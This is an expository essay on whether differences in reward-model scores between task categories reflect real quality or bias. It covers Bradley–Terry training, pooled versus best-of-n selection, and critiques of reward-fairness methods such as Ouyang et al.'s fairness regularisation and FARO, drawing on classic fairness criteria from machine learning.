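# When Reward Differences Between Task Categories Are Signal Rather Than Bias

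## Reward scores, categories and what parity requires

A reward model, usually a slightly modified language model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and to choose their training data. Average scores often differ between kinds of task, between long and short answers, and between answers that concern different groups of people. Reward parity requires scores to follow the same distribution in every category.

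Whether a gap in reward scores between categories is a fault depends on its cause. The gap may be partly signal, a real difference in the quality that the score should measure, and partly bias, a difference that comes from the scoring or the human labels rather than from quality. Some researchers treat unequal scores as unfair and equalise them, while others object that equalising discards signal. There is an older disagreement of the same kind in machine-learning fairness, over whether an algorithm that decides on loans or job applications should accept every group at the same rate even if the groups differ in repayment or performance.

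### How a reward model learns to score

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator, either a person or another AI model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparing answers is easier than grading them. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao gives the example of a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of two. The label records only which answer the annotator preferred, so both may be wrong or both right, as Nathan Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

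To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98.

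Training starts from an ordinary language model. The developer adds a layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, and then adjusts the network until the annotators' actual choices come out as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity to minimise is

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

This loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2, 0.69 when the two tie, and 2.13 when the preferred answer trails by 2. Zhao describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Since the formula uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, training doesn't determine how scores for one prompt should compare with scores for another. Training also discards the strength of each preference. In some early projects, annotators marked that strength on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the marks to a choice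 between two answers before training. Some reward models learn from ratings of single answers instead, and those ratings do carry information about how prompts compare.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of reward scores is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to one prompt, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

Pooled selection keeps the highest-scoring answers from a set that spans many prompts, as in filtering training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) define it as keeping the K = qN highest-scoring answers from a pool of N, where q is the fraction kept and K is rounded to a whole number. They define the kept set's quality as the mean of some outside measure, such as human ratings, over those K answers.

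A score matrix in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how far the results of the two procedures can differ. It covers five prompts with four answers each, and the best scores for the five prompts are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the best answer to each prompt keeps those five answers. Taking the best five of all twenty drops the fifth prompt and keeps a second answer, scored 0.7, to the third prompt. Adding 0.3 to all four scores of the fifth prompt doesn't change which of its answers is best, so best-of-n selects the same answers. But selecting from the whole pool now keeps two answers to the fifth prompt and none to the first. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski state the general rule that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves comparisons within a prompt unchanged but moves whole prompts up or down the common scale.

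In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself, this process can settle on odd answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from π_ref. For a single prompt, Zhao derives the ideal solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, but stretching the scale changes them. Suppose β is 1 and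 two answers start out equally likely. If one scores 1 point higher, it ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other, and if it scores 2 points higher, 7.4 times as likely. Doubling the score differences in one category therefore has the same effect there as halving β. Actual training only approximates this solution.

### Level, margin and spread

Scores can differ between categories in level, margin or spread, and these differences matter for different uses. The level of a prompt, category or group is its average score. A margin is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected answer to the same prompt. Spread is how widely scores vary, either among the answers to one prompt or within one category. In the invented scores below, each category has two prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Spread there is the standard deviation of the category's four scores.

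| Category | Prompt 1 (preferred, rejected) | Prompt 2 (preferred, rejected) | Level | Margin | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4, 0 | 2, −2 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Translation | 1, −3 | −1, −5 | −2 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Summaries | 4, 2 | 0, −2 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Poetry | 7, 3 | −1, −5 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |

Each of the lower rows differs from coding in only one respect: translation has a lower level, summaries have smaller margins, and poetry has a wider spread. The summaries have the same four scores as coding, paired differently, so a histogram of scores by category would show no difference between the two. A wider spread alone can lead to more of a category's answers being selected. If a developer pools all sixteen answers and keeps the best four, they keep two poems, one coding answer, one summary and no translations.

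In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025), Ouyang, Hu and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons in which some pairs concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. Preferred and rejected answers averaged −1.39 and −2.26 on the helpfulness pairs, and −4.15 and −5.23 on the harmlessness pairs. The average reward was nearly 2.9 lower on the harmlessness pairs, but the margin between preferred and rejected answers was similar, at 0.87 for helpfulness and 1.08 for harmlessness, a difference of about 0.2.

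Ouyang and colleagues call this unfair, and they define fairness as a consistent distribution of rewards across different data. But their training method evens out the margin of each pair. Two categories can have equal margins and still differ by any amount in reward level, as the coding and translation rows show, so anyone who demands reward parity needs to specify whether levels, margins or spreads should be equal.

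The size of a gap also means little outside the model that produced it. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) explains that the scale of the scores depends on the training objective and is otherwise arbitrary, so one can add a constant to the scores or multiply them by a positive factor. If one reward model has an average margin of 2 and another has an average margin of 1, that does not show that the first separates good answers from bad ones more sharply.

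### Three fairness criteria, applied to rewards

Research on fairness in machine learning has produced dozens of criteria, most of them variants of three. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) expresses each of the three as a statement of statistical independence. In the notation used here, which differs from the paper's, R is the score, G is the category or group, and Q is the true quality of the answer.

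Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires the score R to be independent of the category G, written R ⊥ G. For a reward model, this means that mathematics answers and poems have the same distribution of scores, including the same average and spread. The condition does not take true quality into account, so a perfect score would violate it wherever the categories differ in quality, as *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) points out.

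Equalized odds, or separation, requires the score to be independent of the category among answers of the same true quality (R ⊥ G | Q). A poem and a proof of equal quality must have the same chance of a high score, whether both are good or both are bad. Average scores may still differ between categories, but only if the quality of the answers differs too.

Calibration reverses the condition to Q ⊥ G | R, meaning that among answers with the same score, true quality is independent of category. The strict form applies to scores that are probabilities, and requires that 80 percent of the answers scored 0.8 in any category be good. Rewards have no such natural scale, so the usable version requires that a score of 3 indicate the same quality for a poem as for a proof. A reward model could meet this requirement without distinguishing good poems from bad ones, by giving them all one middling score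 that matched their average quality.

The criteria can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 mathematics answers and 40 of 100 poems are good, so the base rates, or shares of good answers, are 0.6 and 0.4. A filter that passes 90 percent of the good answers and 10 percent of the bad ones in each category satisfies equalized odds. But it violates demographic parity, because it keeps 54 + 4 = 58 mathematics answers and 36 + 6 = 42 poems. It also violates calibration, because 93 percent of the mathematics answers it keeps are good, compared with 86 percent of the poems it keeps. When base rates differ, a filter that makes mistakes cannot in general satisfy both equalized odds and calibration.

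*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) applies these criteria to a reward model's preference probabilities instead of its raw scores. The groups are defined by attributes such as the sex of the user or of a person described in the prompt. The paper's version of demographic parity takes the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice, averages it within each group, and limits how far the averages may differ. This is a form of parity in margins, so lowering every score in one group by 3 points would not affect it. The paper's version of equalized odds conditions on whether the reward model ranked the pair as the human did, which depends on the scores, whereas the standard definition conditions on the truth.

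### A gap that the scores cannot explain

Suppose half the answers in a pool belong to category A and half to category B. Scores in both categories are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 0 in A and −1 in B. A developer keeps the top-scoring half of the pool. By symmetry, the cut-off is midway between the two means, at −0.5, so the developer keeps 69.1 percent of A and 30.9 percent of B.

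The developer could instead equalise the levels by centering, which means subtracting each category's average from its scores. Here that adds 1 to every score in B. The cut-off moves to 0, and half of each category passes.

Which set is better depends on what the gap of 1 stands for. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adding up the values above a point c and dividing by the number of all draws, including those below c, gives φ(c), the height of the bell curve at c. The calculation uses φ(0.5) = φ(−0.5) = 0.352 and φ(0) = 0.399.

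In the first case, the reward model under-scores B by exactly 1 and is otherwise perfect, so true quality has mean 0 in both categories. Selecting by raw scores keeps A answers with quality above −0.5 but only B answers with quality above 0.5, and the kept answers have a mean quality of (0.352 + 0.352) / (0.691 + 0.309) = 0.704. After equalising, the threshold is 0 for both categories, and the mean rises to (0.399 + 0.399) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.798.

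If the scores are right and B answers really are worse by 1, selection keeps the same answers as before, but each B answer it keeps is worth 1 less. Selecting by raw scores then yields 0.704 − 0.309 = 0.396 (the last digit is off because of rounding), and selecting after equalising yields 0.798 − 0.5 = 0.298.

| Mean true quality of the kept set | Raw scores | Equalised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model under-scores B by 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
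| B is really worse by 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

An identity from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gives the difference in quality between two kept sets of the same size as the fraction of the set that is replaced, times the difference in mean quality between the answers that enter and those that leave. Here equalising replaces 19.1 percent of the kept set. The answers that leave are A answers with scores between −0.5 and 0, and their mean quality is −0.245. The answers that enter are B answers with scores between −1 and −0.5. Their mean quality is 0.245 if the reward model under-scored them and −0.755 if it did not. Equalising therefore changes quality by 0.191 × 0.490 = +0.094 if the B answers were under-scored and by 0.191 × (−0.510) = −0.098 if they were not.

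The gap may also be part signal and part bias. If a fraction s of it is real, raw selection yields 0.704 − 0.309s and equalised selection yields 0.798 − 0.5s, which are equal when s is about 0.49. At s = 0.5, both yield about 0.55, while adding 0.5 to each B score would yield 0.57 by removing only the bias. Corrections can range from none (raw scores) to full parity, and the best one depends on s.

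Every score is the same in all of these cases, so no analysis of the scores alone can reveal s. Demographic parity does not help either, since the raw scores violate it whatever the cause of the gap. Equalized odds and calibration distinguish the two pure cases. If the reward model under-scores B, an answer of true quality 0 scores 0 in A and −1 in B, which violates equalized odds, and an answer that scores 0 has quality 0 in A and 1 in B, which violates calibration. If the difference is real, the raw scores satisfy both criteria, and equalising the scores violates them. Checking either criterion requires a measure of quality that does not come from the reward model.

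## The case for equal reward distributions

Without an outside measure of quality, a developer cannot tell how much of a score gap is real. Ouyang and colleagues still argue for evening out rewards. Given two prompts of different kinds, a Bradley–Terry reward model can rank each prompt's preferred answer above its rejected one and still score the rejected answer to one prompt above the preferred answer to the other. On HH-RLHF, their reward model scored rejected helpfulness answers nearly 2 points above preferred harmlessness answers on average. Training pushes a language model toward high scores, so they expect the model to favour one type of data over the other.

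Ouyang and colleagues call this "reward unfairness" and treat several known problems as cases of it. The distribution of rewards varies with the length of the answer in length bias, with the kind of task in category bias, and with the gender or nationality of the people in the text in social bias. Earlier remedies mostly target one bias at a time, for example by penalising long answers. Ouyang and colleagues want one correction that doesn't require a list of biases in advance. This is probably the most attractive part of their proposal, because a developer can only write a targeted penalty for a bias that someone has already noticed.

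### Their reply to the obvious objection

Ouyang and colleagues argue that reward distributions should be as even as possible across domains, to avoid trouble in rejection sampling (keeping high-scoring answers and discarding the rest) and in reinforcement learning. With the reward gap in HH-RLHF, they expect the language model to become more helpful and to neglect harmlessness. One objection is that a rejected answer in one domain may be better than a preferred answer in another. They accept that a rejected answer can deserve a higher score than a preferred one when both respond to the same prompt. If annotators compare the top two of four ranked answers and then the bottom two, the loser of the top pair should outscore the winner of the bottom pair. Across domains, however, they reply that absolute reward values are generally incomparable and that the distributions should still be kept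 even.

The reply is stronger because Bradley–Terry training compares answers only within a prompt. Harmlessness answers score nearly 3 points lower than helpfulness answers, but that gap could be removed without contradicting any of the human labels. If a developer has to pool the two categories anyway, a common distribution at least prevents an accidental result of training from determining how much of each category is kept.

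But if nobody can compare a score of 2 on a helpfulness prompt with a score of 2 on a harmlessness prompt, there is also no basis for saying that the two categories should have the same average score. Selecting answers from a pool where the averages are equal treats the average answer in each category as equally good, which is itself a comparison between categories. A developer who distrusts all such comparisons could avoid pooling and pick the best answers to each prompt separately.

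The worry is weaker for reinforcement learning than for rejection sampling. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the ideal solution for that prompt unchanged, so a low level on harmlessness prompts does not by itself make a harmful answer more attractive. The language model would learn to neglect harmlessness if the reward model got the margin between two answers wrong and scored a harmful answer above a refusal of the same request. Actual training only approximates the ideal solution, so levels may still have some effect. Ouyang and colleagues tested their trained language models on general instruction-following and conversation, not on harmlessness, so they did not measure this effect.

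### Measuring evenness

The method comes from the theory of resource allocation, which deals with problems such as dividing network capacity among users. Ouyang and colleagues treat rewards as the resource. "Utility" is how well the rewards match human preferences, and "fairness" is how evenly they fall across the data. Unlike network capacity, rewards are not in limited supply, so the usual limit on the total does not apply.

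They require three things of a fairness measure. It must change smoothly as the amounts change, it must ignore the overall scale, and with two recipients it must rise as their shares approach equality. A family of functions that Tian Lan and colleagues published in 2010 meets all three. For amounts a₁, …, aₙ it is

F(a) = sign(1 − τ) · [Σᵢ (aᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼ)^(1−τ)]^(1/τ),

where the constant τ selects one member of the family. Setting τ to −1 gives (Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ², which is n times Jain's index, a measure of evenness from 1984:

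J(a) = (Σaᵢ)² / (n · Σaᵢ²).

For positive amounts, J is 1 when all are equal and approaches 1/n when one recipient gets nearly everything. Amounts of 2 and 2 give 4² / (2 · 8) = 1. Amounts of 3 and 1 give 4² / (2 · 10) = 0.8. Amounts of 6 and 2 also give 0.8, because J depends only on the proportions.

In reward-model training, each amount aᵢ is the margin of one pair. Ouyang and colleagues describe the recipients as categories, lengths or genders, but the formula contains no category labels. As a result, the method needs no list of biases, and it treats a difference between two coding pairs the same way as a difference between a coding pair and a poetry pair.

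Margins can also be negative, but the fairness measure assumes nonnegative amounts. A reward model that ranks two pairs wrongly by 2 points each gets a perfect J of 1, and only the utility term counts against it. For τ = 0.5, one of the values Ouyang and colleagues tried, the formula takes the square root of each margin's share, which is not a real number when the share is negative.

### Two training objectives

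Utility is the usual Bradley–Terry quantity, the average of log σ(aᵢ). The additive version of the method, Fairness Regularization, maximises

average of log σ(aᵢ) + α · F(a),

where α sets the weight of fairness. With margins of 2 and 2, the average Bradley–Terry loss is 0.13, and with 3 and 1 it is 0.18, so ordinary training already leans toward even margins when their sum is fixed. At τ = −1 and α = 0.1, the settings Ouyang and colleagues usually choose, the fairness term adds 0.20 for the even margins and 0.16 for the uneven ones, and strengthens that lean.

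The multiplicative version, Fairness Coefficient, multiplies utility by F(a)^γ, with γ usually 0.5. The published formula has a sign problem. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so utility is always below zero, and a larger F makes it more negative. Suppose an even and an uneven set of margins have the same average loss of 0.20, but F is 2 for the even set and 1.6 for the uneven one. The published loss is 0.20 · √2 = 0.28 for the even set and 0.20 · √1.6 = 0.25 for the uneven set. Training minimises the loss, so it would favour the uneven margins. A negative exponent fixes this, giving 0.14 for the even set and 0.16 for the uneven one. Ouyang and colleagues report that the multiplicative version evened out rewards, so their code may differ from the formula in the paper.

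### What the experiments found

Ouyang and colleagues trained a standard reward model and both fair versions on HH-RLHF. They measured accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, on held-out HH-RLHF pairs and on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. Accuracy hardly changed. On RewardBench it was 78.1 percent for the standard model, 78.4 for the additive version and 77.5 for the multiplicative one, and on HH-RLHF it was between 73.5 and 74.0 for all three. The largest single change was in the multiplicative version, which dropped from 57.0 to 53.3 percent on RewardBench's hard chat questions. The fair versions also brought the reward distributions for helpful and harmless data closer together, as well as those for short and long answers.

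Ouyang and colleagues conclude that fairness came without a loss of performance. That is about right for ranking responses to the same prompt. But critics of parity are concerned about losing real differences in quality between categories, and accuracy on pairs does not measure that loss. It does not depend on reward levels, so a reward model could lose all of those differences and keep the same accuracy.

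The data-selection test has a similar limit. Ouyang and colleagues drew up to 64 answers from a language model for each prompt in AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an automated judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The fair reward models picked better answers than the standard one from the same number of samples, and needed fewer samples to reach the same quality. This favours the method, but AlpacaEval 2 takes one answer per prompt, so the test is best-of-n sampling, in which levels cancel out. The smaller gap between categories therefore did not cause the improvement. The test also does not examine pooled selection, and there is evidence that centering, which removes level differences directly, makes pooled selection worse.

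Ouyang and colleagues also applied the method to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Here the fairness function acts on margins in DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Their comparison included R-DPO, a variant of DPO that penalises length, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without a correction for length, and scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

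| Method | Llama 3: corrected win rate | Llama 3: raw win rate | Llama 3: MT-Bench | Qwen2.5: corrected win rate | Qwen2.5: raw win rate | Qwen2.5: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.7 | 14.2 | 6.46 | 18.9 | 13.2 | 6.59 |
| DPO, additive fairness | 20.5 | 15.7 | 6.70 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 7.24 |
| DPO, multiplicative fairness | 21.1 | 17.0 | 6.58 | 19.7 | 14.5 | 7.00 |
| R-DPO | 20.9 | 11.2 | 6.48 | 20.0 | 10.2 | 7.05 |
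| KTO | 19.4 | 16.6 | 6.64 | 17.8 | 14.4 | 6.72 |

Both fair versions beat plain DPO on every measure. R-DPO does about as well on the length-corrected win rate, so much of that gain may come from curbing length. Curbing length can't explain all of it, since the raw win rates rose too. The choice of τ mattered little. The additive version's length-corrected win rate on Llama 3 stayed between 19.7 and 20.5 across five values of τ from −5 to 10.

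The weight given to fairness mattered more. As Ouyang and colleagues raised α from 0 to 0.15, results on both benchmarks improved and then declined, and γ showed a similar pattern. They attribute the decline to too much emphasis on fairness at the expense of utility. So even in these experiments, full parity was not the best setting.

The test for social bias used CrowS-Pairs, a dataset that pairs a more stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one. The standard reward model tended to score the more stereotypical sentences higher, and the fair versions narrowed the difference. That is an improvement, but equality is an odd target here, because a developer who wants a language model to avoid stereotypes would want the more stereotypical sentence to score lower.

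### What the penalty evens out

Both objectives depend only on margins, so neither requires equal reward levels. The helpful and harmless distributions still moved closer together, probably because one network produces all the scores and training it toward different margins also shifts its levels. The plots of HH-RLHF rewards show that training controls levels only loosely, since rewards run from about −12 to 2 for the standard reward model and from about −2 to 10 for the additive version. This side effect may not recur with other data or another network.

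The penalty instead acts on the difference between a clear-cut pair and a close call. If 95 percent of annotators would choose the better answer in one pair and 60 percent in another, the correct Bradley–Terry margins are 2.94 and 0.41. Jain's index for the two is 0.64, so the correct reward model is quite unfair by this measure. If both pairs had to share one margin, the best compromise would be 1.24, which predicts 77.5 percent agreement on each. The reward model would then understate the clear preference and overstate the weak one.

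The penalty could still help in practice for reasons unrelated to parity between categories. Reward models can become overconfident on easy pairs, and limiting the largest margins may let training focus more on difficult ones. That would explain better choices within a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues did not compare their penalty with one that evens out margins only within each category, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

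### FARO and equal accuracy between groups

Choi and colleagues are concerned instead that a reward model passes distortions in preference data on to the language model. The data can reflect annotators' prejudices or over-represent the people who happened to answer the survey. Their method, Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), uses labels for groups of people and distinguishes sensitive attributes, which should not affect the result, from unrestricted ones, which may. For example, a tutoring chatbot may adapt its advice to a student's age but not to their gender.

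FARO can impose one of three constraints. Two are its versions of demographic parity and equalized odds. The third, which Choi and colleagues call counterfactual fairness, compares groups only among cases with the same unrestricted attribute, such as students of the same age.

None of these requires equal scores. Demographic parity in FARO amounts to equal accuracy, where accuracy is the average probability of the human choice rather than a count of correct predictions. An earlier draft by Choi and colleagues describes the aim of fairness in the same terms. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how well a reward model agrees with each group of users from how much it favours responses associated with each group. FARO's demographic parity concerns agreement.

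Equal agreement is a more intuitive fairness requirement than equal scores. A reward model that predicts one group's preferences well and another's poorly will train a chatbot that serves the second group worse. Choi and colleagues also argue that the correction should be made during training, because methods that adjust decision thresholds afterwards leave the underlying probabilities wrong.

Requiring equal agreement with human choices can erase real differences too. Suppose annotators choose the better answer 90 percent of the time on prompts about group A and 70 percent of the time on prompts about group B, and the reward model predicts exactly these rates. The average probability it assigns to the human choice is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82 for A and 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.58 for B. This difference of 0.24 violates FARO's demographic parity, although every predicted rate is correct.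 Even complete certainty about the better answer would raise B's average only to 0.70. To lower A's average to 0.58, the model would have to predict that annotators choose the better answer on A's prompts 60 percent of the time instead of the correct 90 percent.

### How FARO trains, and what it guarantees

FARO adds to the Bradley–Terry loss a penalty for each violated constraint. Training alternates between adjusting the reward model to reduce the total and raising the penalty on any constraint the model still violates. To save computation, FARO compares every other group with one reference group instead of comparing all pairs, so nine groups need 8 comparisons instead of 36. If two groups are each within 0.02 of the reference, they are within 0.04 of each other.

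Choi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the remaining violation is at most

ρ + Õ(R/√T) + O(√(log(1/δ) / n_min)).

Here ρ is the error left by the first step, R is a cap on the penalties, T is the number of rounds, and n_min is the size of the smallest group. More computation shrinks the first two terms, but only more data shrinks the last, and halving it takes four times as many examples from the smallest group. The proof assumes that violations are a convex function of the reward model's parameters. This is generally not true of neural networks, so for an actual reward model the bound can serve as a guide but isn't guaranteed to hold.

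Another theorem states that a fair reward model yields a language model at least as fair as an ordinary reward model would, up to a small slack. The earlier draft makes this result conditional on "standard monotonicity assumptions", and the proof in the 2026 version still assumes that smaller fairness violations in the reward produce smaller ones in the language model. This assumption can fail when rewards vary within a group. Suppose a reward model gives the human choice a probability of 0.75 on every pair in group A, and of 0.99 on half the pairs in group B and 0.51 on the other half. Both averages are 0.75, so FARO's demographic parity holds exactly. A language model trained on this reward with β = 0.5, starting from equal chances for the two answers, gives the human choice an average probability of 0.90 in A and 0.76 in B. A reward model with 0.75 throughout A and 0.74 throughout B would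 violate parity slightly, yet after the same training the groups would differ by only 0.01.

Another bound shows that fine-tuning can increase unfairness by at most √(2 · KL), where KL is the distance from the starting model. This limit is 0.2 at a KL of 0.02 and rises to 1 at a KL of 0.5. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so at that point the bound is no longer informative.

### FARO's results

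Choi and colleagues first tested FARO on ACSEmployment, a classification task that uses US census records to predict whether a person has a job. The demographic-parity version cut the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007, while a method that adjusts a finished classifier cut it only to 0.026. Accuracy rose from 87.7 to 88.9 percent, a change within the margin of error, and calibration error fell from 0.115 to 0.105. Each constraint did best on its own measure and did not reliably improve the others. For example, the equalized-odds gap was 0.111 under demographic parity and 0.112 for the unconstrained classifier. These results show that the optimisation works on a tabular task, which is quite different from scoring a chatbot's answers.

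The language-model tests used reward models trained on PRISM, a preference dataset that records who the annotators were. On ambiguous questions from BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on stereotypes, the demographic-parity version lowered Gemma 2 2B's bias score from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell from 63.9 to 63.2 percent. Bias fell from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3 Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The baseline in each case was the original language model, not an unconstrained reward model trained on the same preferences, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM data rather than the fairness constraint.

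### Making scores independent of category

Some researchers ask for literally equal scores. *Idea*, a position paper on fairness constraints as reliability guarantees, proposes minimising the mutual information between reward scores and sensitive categories. Mutual information is zero only when the score reveals nothing about the category, so the goal is full demographic parity, with equal levels and spreads of scores across categories. The reward model is trained adversarially, in a minimax game against an opponent. *GUARD* pursues the same objective and describes the resulting reward models as "verifiably category-independent". Both papers report nearly neutral scores on CrowS-Pairs and smaller disparities on HH-RLHF after reinforcement learning. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks reward models for parity across academic fields.

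*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also uses information theory, to remove the influence of a named attribute such as length. Length, the paper's own example, is difficult to handle this way because it carries some information about quality. People usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive answers, and those answers contain more words.

The difficulty is greatest for the categories in *Idea*, which are types of harm defined by experts, including 19 in the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. If answers in one category are on average more dangerous than answers in another, a score that is independent of the category cannot reflect that difference.

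## The case for letting real differences show

The problem also arises with harmless content. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 mathematics answers, of which 600 are good, and 1,000 poems, of which 300 are good. A perfect reward model gives every good response 1 and every bad response 0. A developer who keeps the 900 highest-scoring responses gets all 900 good ones.

Under demographic parity, the developer would have to keep 450 answers from each category. All 450 mathematics answers would be good, but there are only 300 good poems, so the other 150 poems would be bad. The developer would keep 750 good answers in total and throw away 150 good mathematics answers.

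The loss depends on how many answers the developer wants. With 600 places, no good answers are lost, because each category has enough of them to fill a quota of 300. The loss is largest at 900 places, which is exactly the number of good answers, and it disappears at 1,200.

Centering, which equalises only the average scores, would do no harm here. It subtracts 0.6 from the mathematics scores and 0.3 from the poetry scores. Good answers then score 0.4 in mathematics and 0.7 in poetry, bad ones score −0.6 and −0.3, and the top 900 are still the good ones. With finer grades of quality, centering can also do harm, as it did in the earlier pool of normally distributed scores.

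Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that if repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a lender who approves exactly the people who will repay, though such a lender can hardly count as discriminatory. They instead propose two criteria that perfect prediction satisfies, equalized odds and the weaker equal opportunity. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group.

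The cost comparison uses 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with default rates for four racial groups. A hypothetical lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. The lender makes the most profit by setting a separate threshold for each group, and the table shows how much of that profit remains under other rules.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit (percent) |
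|---|---|
| Same threshold for every group | 99.3 |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8 |
| Equalized odds | 80.2 |
| Demographic parity | 69.8 |

Parity cost the lender about four times as much as equal opportunity. A single threshold cost the least, but among people who would have repaid, it made loans much harder to get for black people than for others. Parity reversed that disadvantage. These figures measure only the lender's profit, so they don't show which rule is best for borrowers.

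Equalized odds was expensive because the lender had to classify borrowers in every group only as accurately as those in the group whose defaults were hardest to predict. Similarly, if a reward model scores proofs accurately and poems badly, equalized odds would require it to score proofs badly too.

### Equal shares of the wrong answers

Parity also says nothing about which members of a group to select. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give three examples:

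- An organisation looking for talent recruits economists from two groups, unaware that the most talented people in one of them go into engineering. It recruits equal shares but misses the best people in that group.
- A firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority, to build a record that seems to justify rejecting the minority later.
- An advertiser reaches equal shares of two groups, but picks people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who are unlikely to want it in the other.

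Hardt's blog post *approaching fairness* (2016) describes a luxury hotel chain that sends a promotion to wealthy white people and to less affluent black people, who are unlikely to visit.

The first example has a close counterpart in pooled selection. Suppose the reward model judges mathematics perfectly but can't tell good poems from bad ones. With a quota of 450 for each category, the developer keeps 450 good mathematics answers and 450 random poems, of which about 135 are good. The selection satisfies parity, but about 315 of the 900 answers are bad poems. As Hardt and colleagues point out, this can happen without malice when there is little training data for one group.

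Dwork and colleagues prefer a rule that similar individuals should be treated similarly. Any two individuals' chances of selection may differ by at most d(x, y), a distance from 0 to 1 that measures how different individuals x and y are for the task. The paper proves that the largest gap in selection rates this rule allows between two groups is their earthmover distance, the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move to make it match the other.

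In the pool, 60 percent of the mathematics answers and 30 percent of the poems are good. Let the distance be 0 between answers of equal quality and 1 between a good answer and a bad one. Making the mathematics answers match the poems means turning 30 percent of all mathematics answers from good to bad, so the earthmover distance between the categories is 0.3. Perfect selection keeps all the good answers and no others, so the selection rates also differ by 0.3, the largest gap the rule allows. If the two categories had the same share of good answers, the rule would require parity.

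Dwork and colleagues do not reject parity in every case. They also give a method for affirmative action that imposes parity between groups while still treating similar members of the same group alike.

### One threshold and misleading averages

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) recommends estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same threshold to everyone. Its main example is a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. Let r be the probability that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, c the cost of detention and b the benefit of preventing the crime. Detention is worthwhile when r · b ≥ c, or r ≥ c/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold is 0.5. Group membership does not appear in the formula, so a judge who used different thresholds for different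 groups would release some defendants who were riskier than others in detention.

Suppose the category B answers in the earlier pool of normally distributed scores really are worse by 1 point. Equalising the scores then sets the quality threshold at 0 for A and −1 for B. The developer could gain almost 1 point of quality by replacing the worst B answer kept with the best A answer rejected.

Group averages can't show whether two groups faced the same threshold. Selection by raw scores applied a threshold of −0.5 to both categories, but the A answers it kept have an average quality of 0.51 and the B answers 0.14. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that B had a lower threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality, because averages depend on cases far from the threshold. They make the same point about error rates, which also differ between groups when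 the distribution of risk differs.

A single threshold works only if a given score means the same thing in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that this was not true of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50 percent of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. They therefore support risk estimates that take gender into account. By the same reasoning, a developer should add points to poems that the reward model scores too low, but only until equal scores indicate equal quality.

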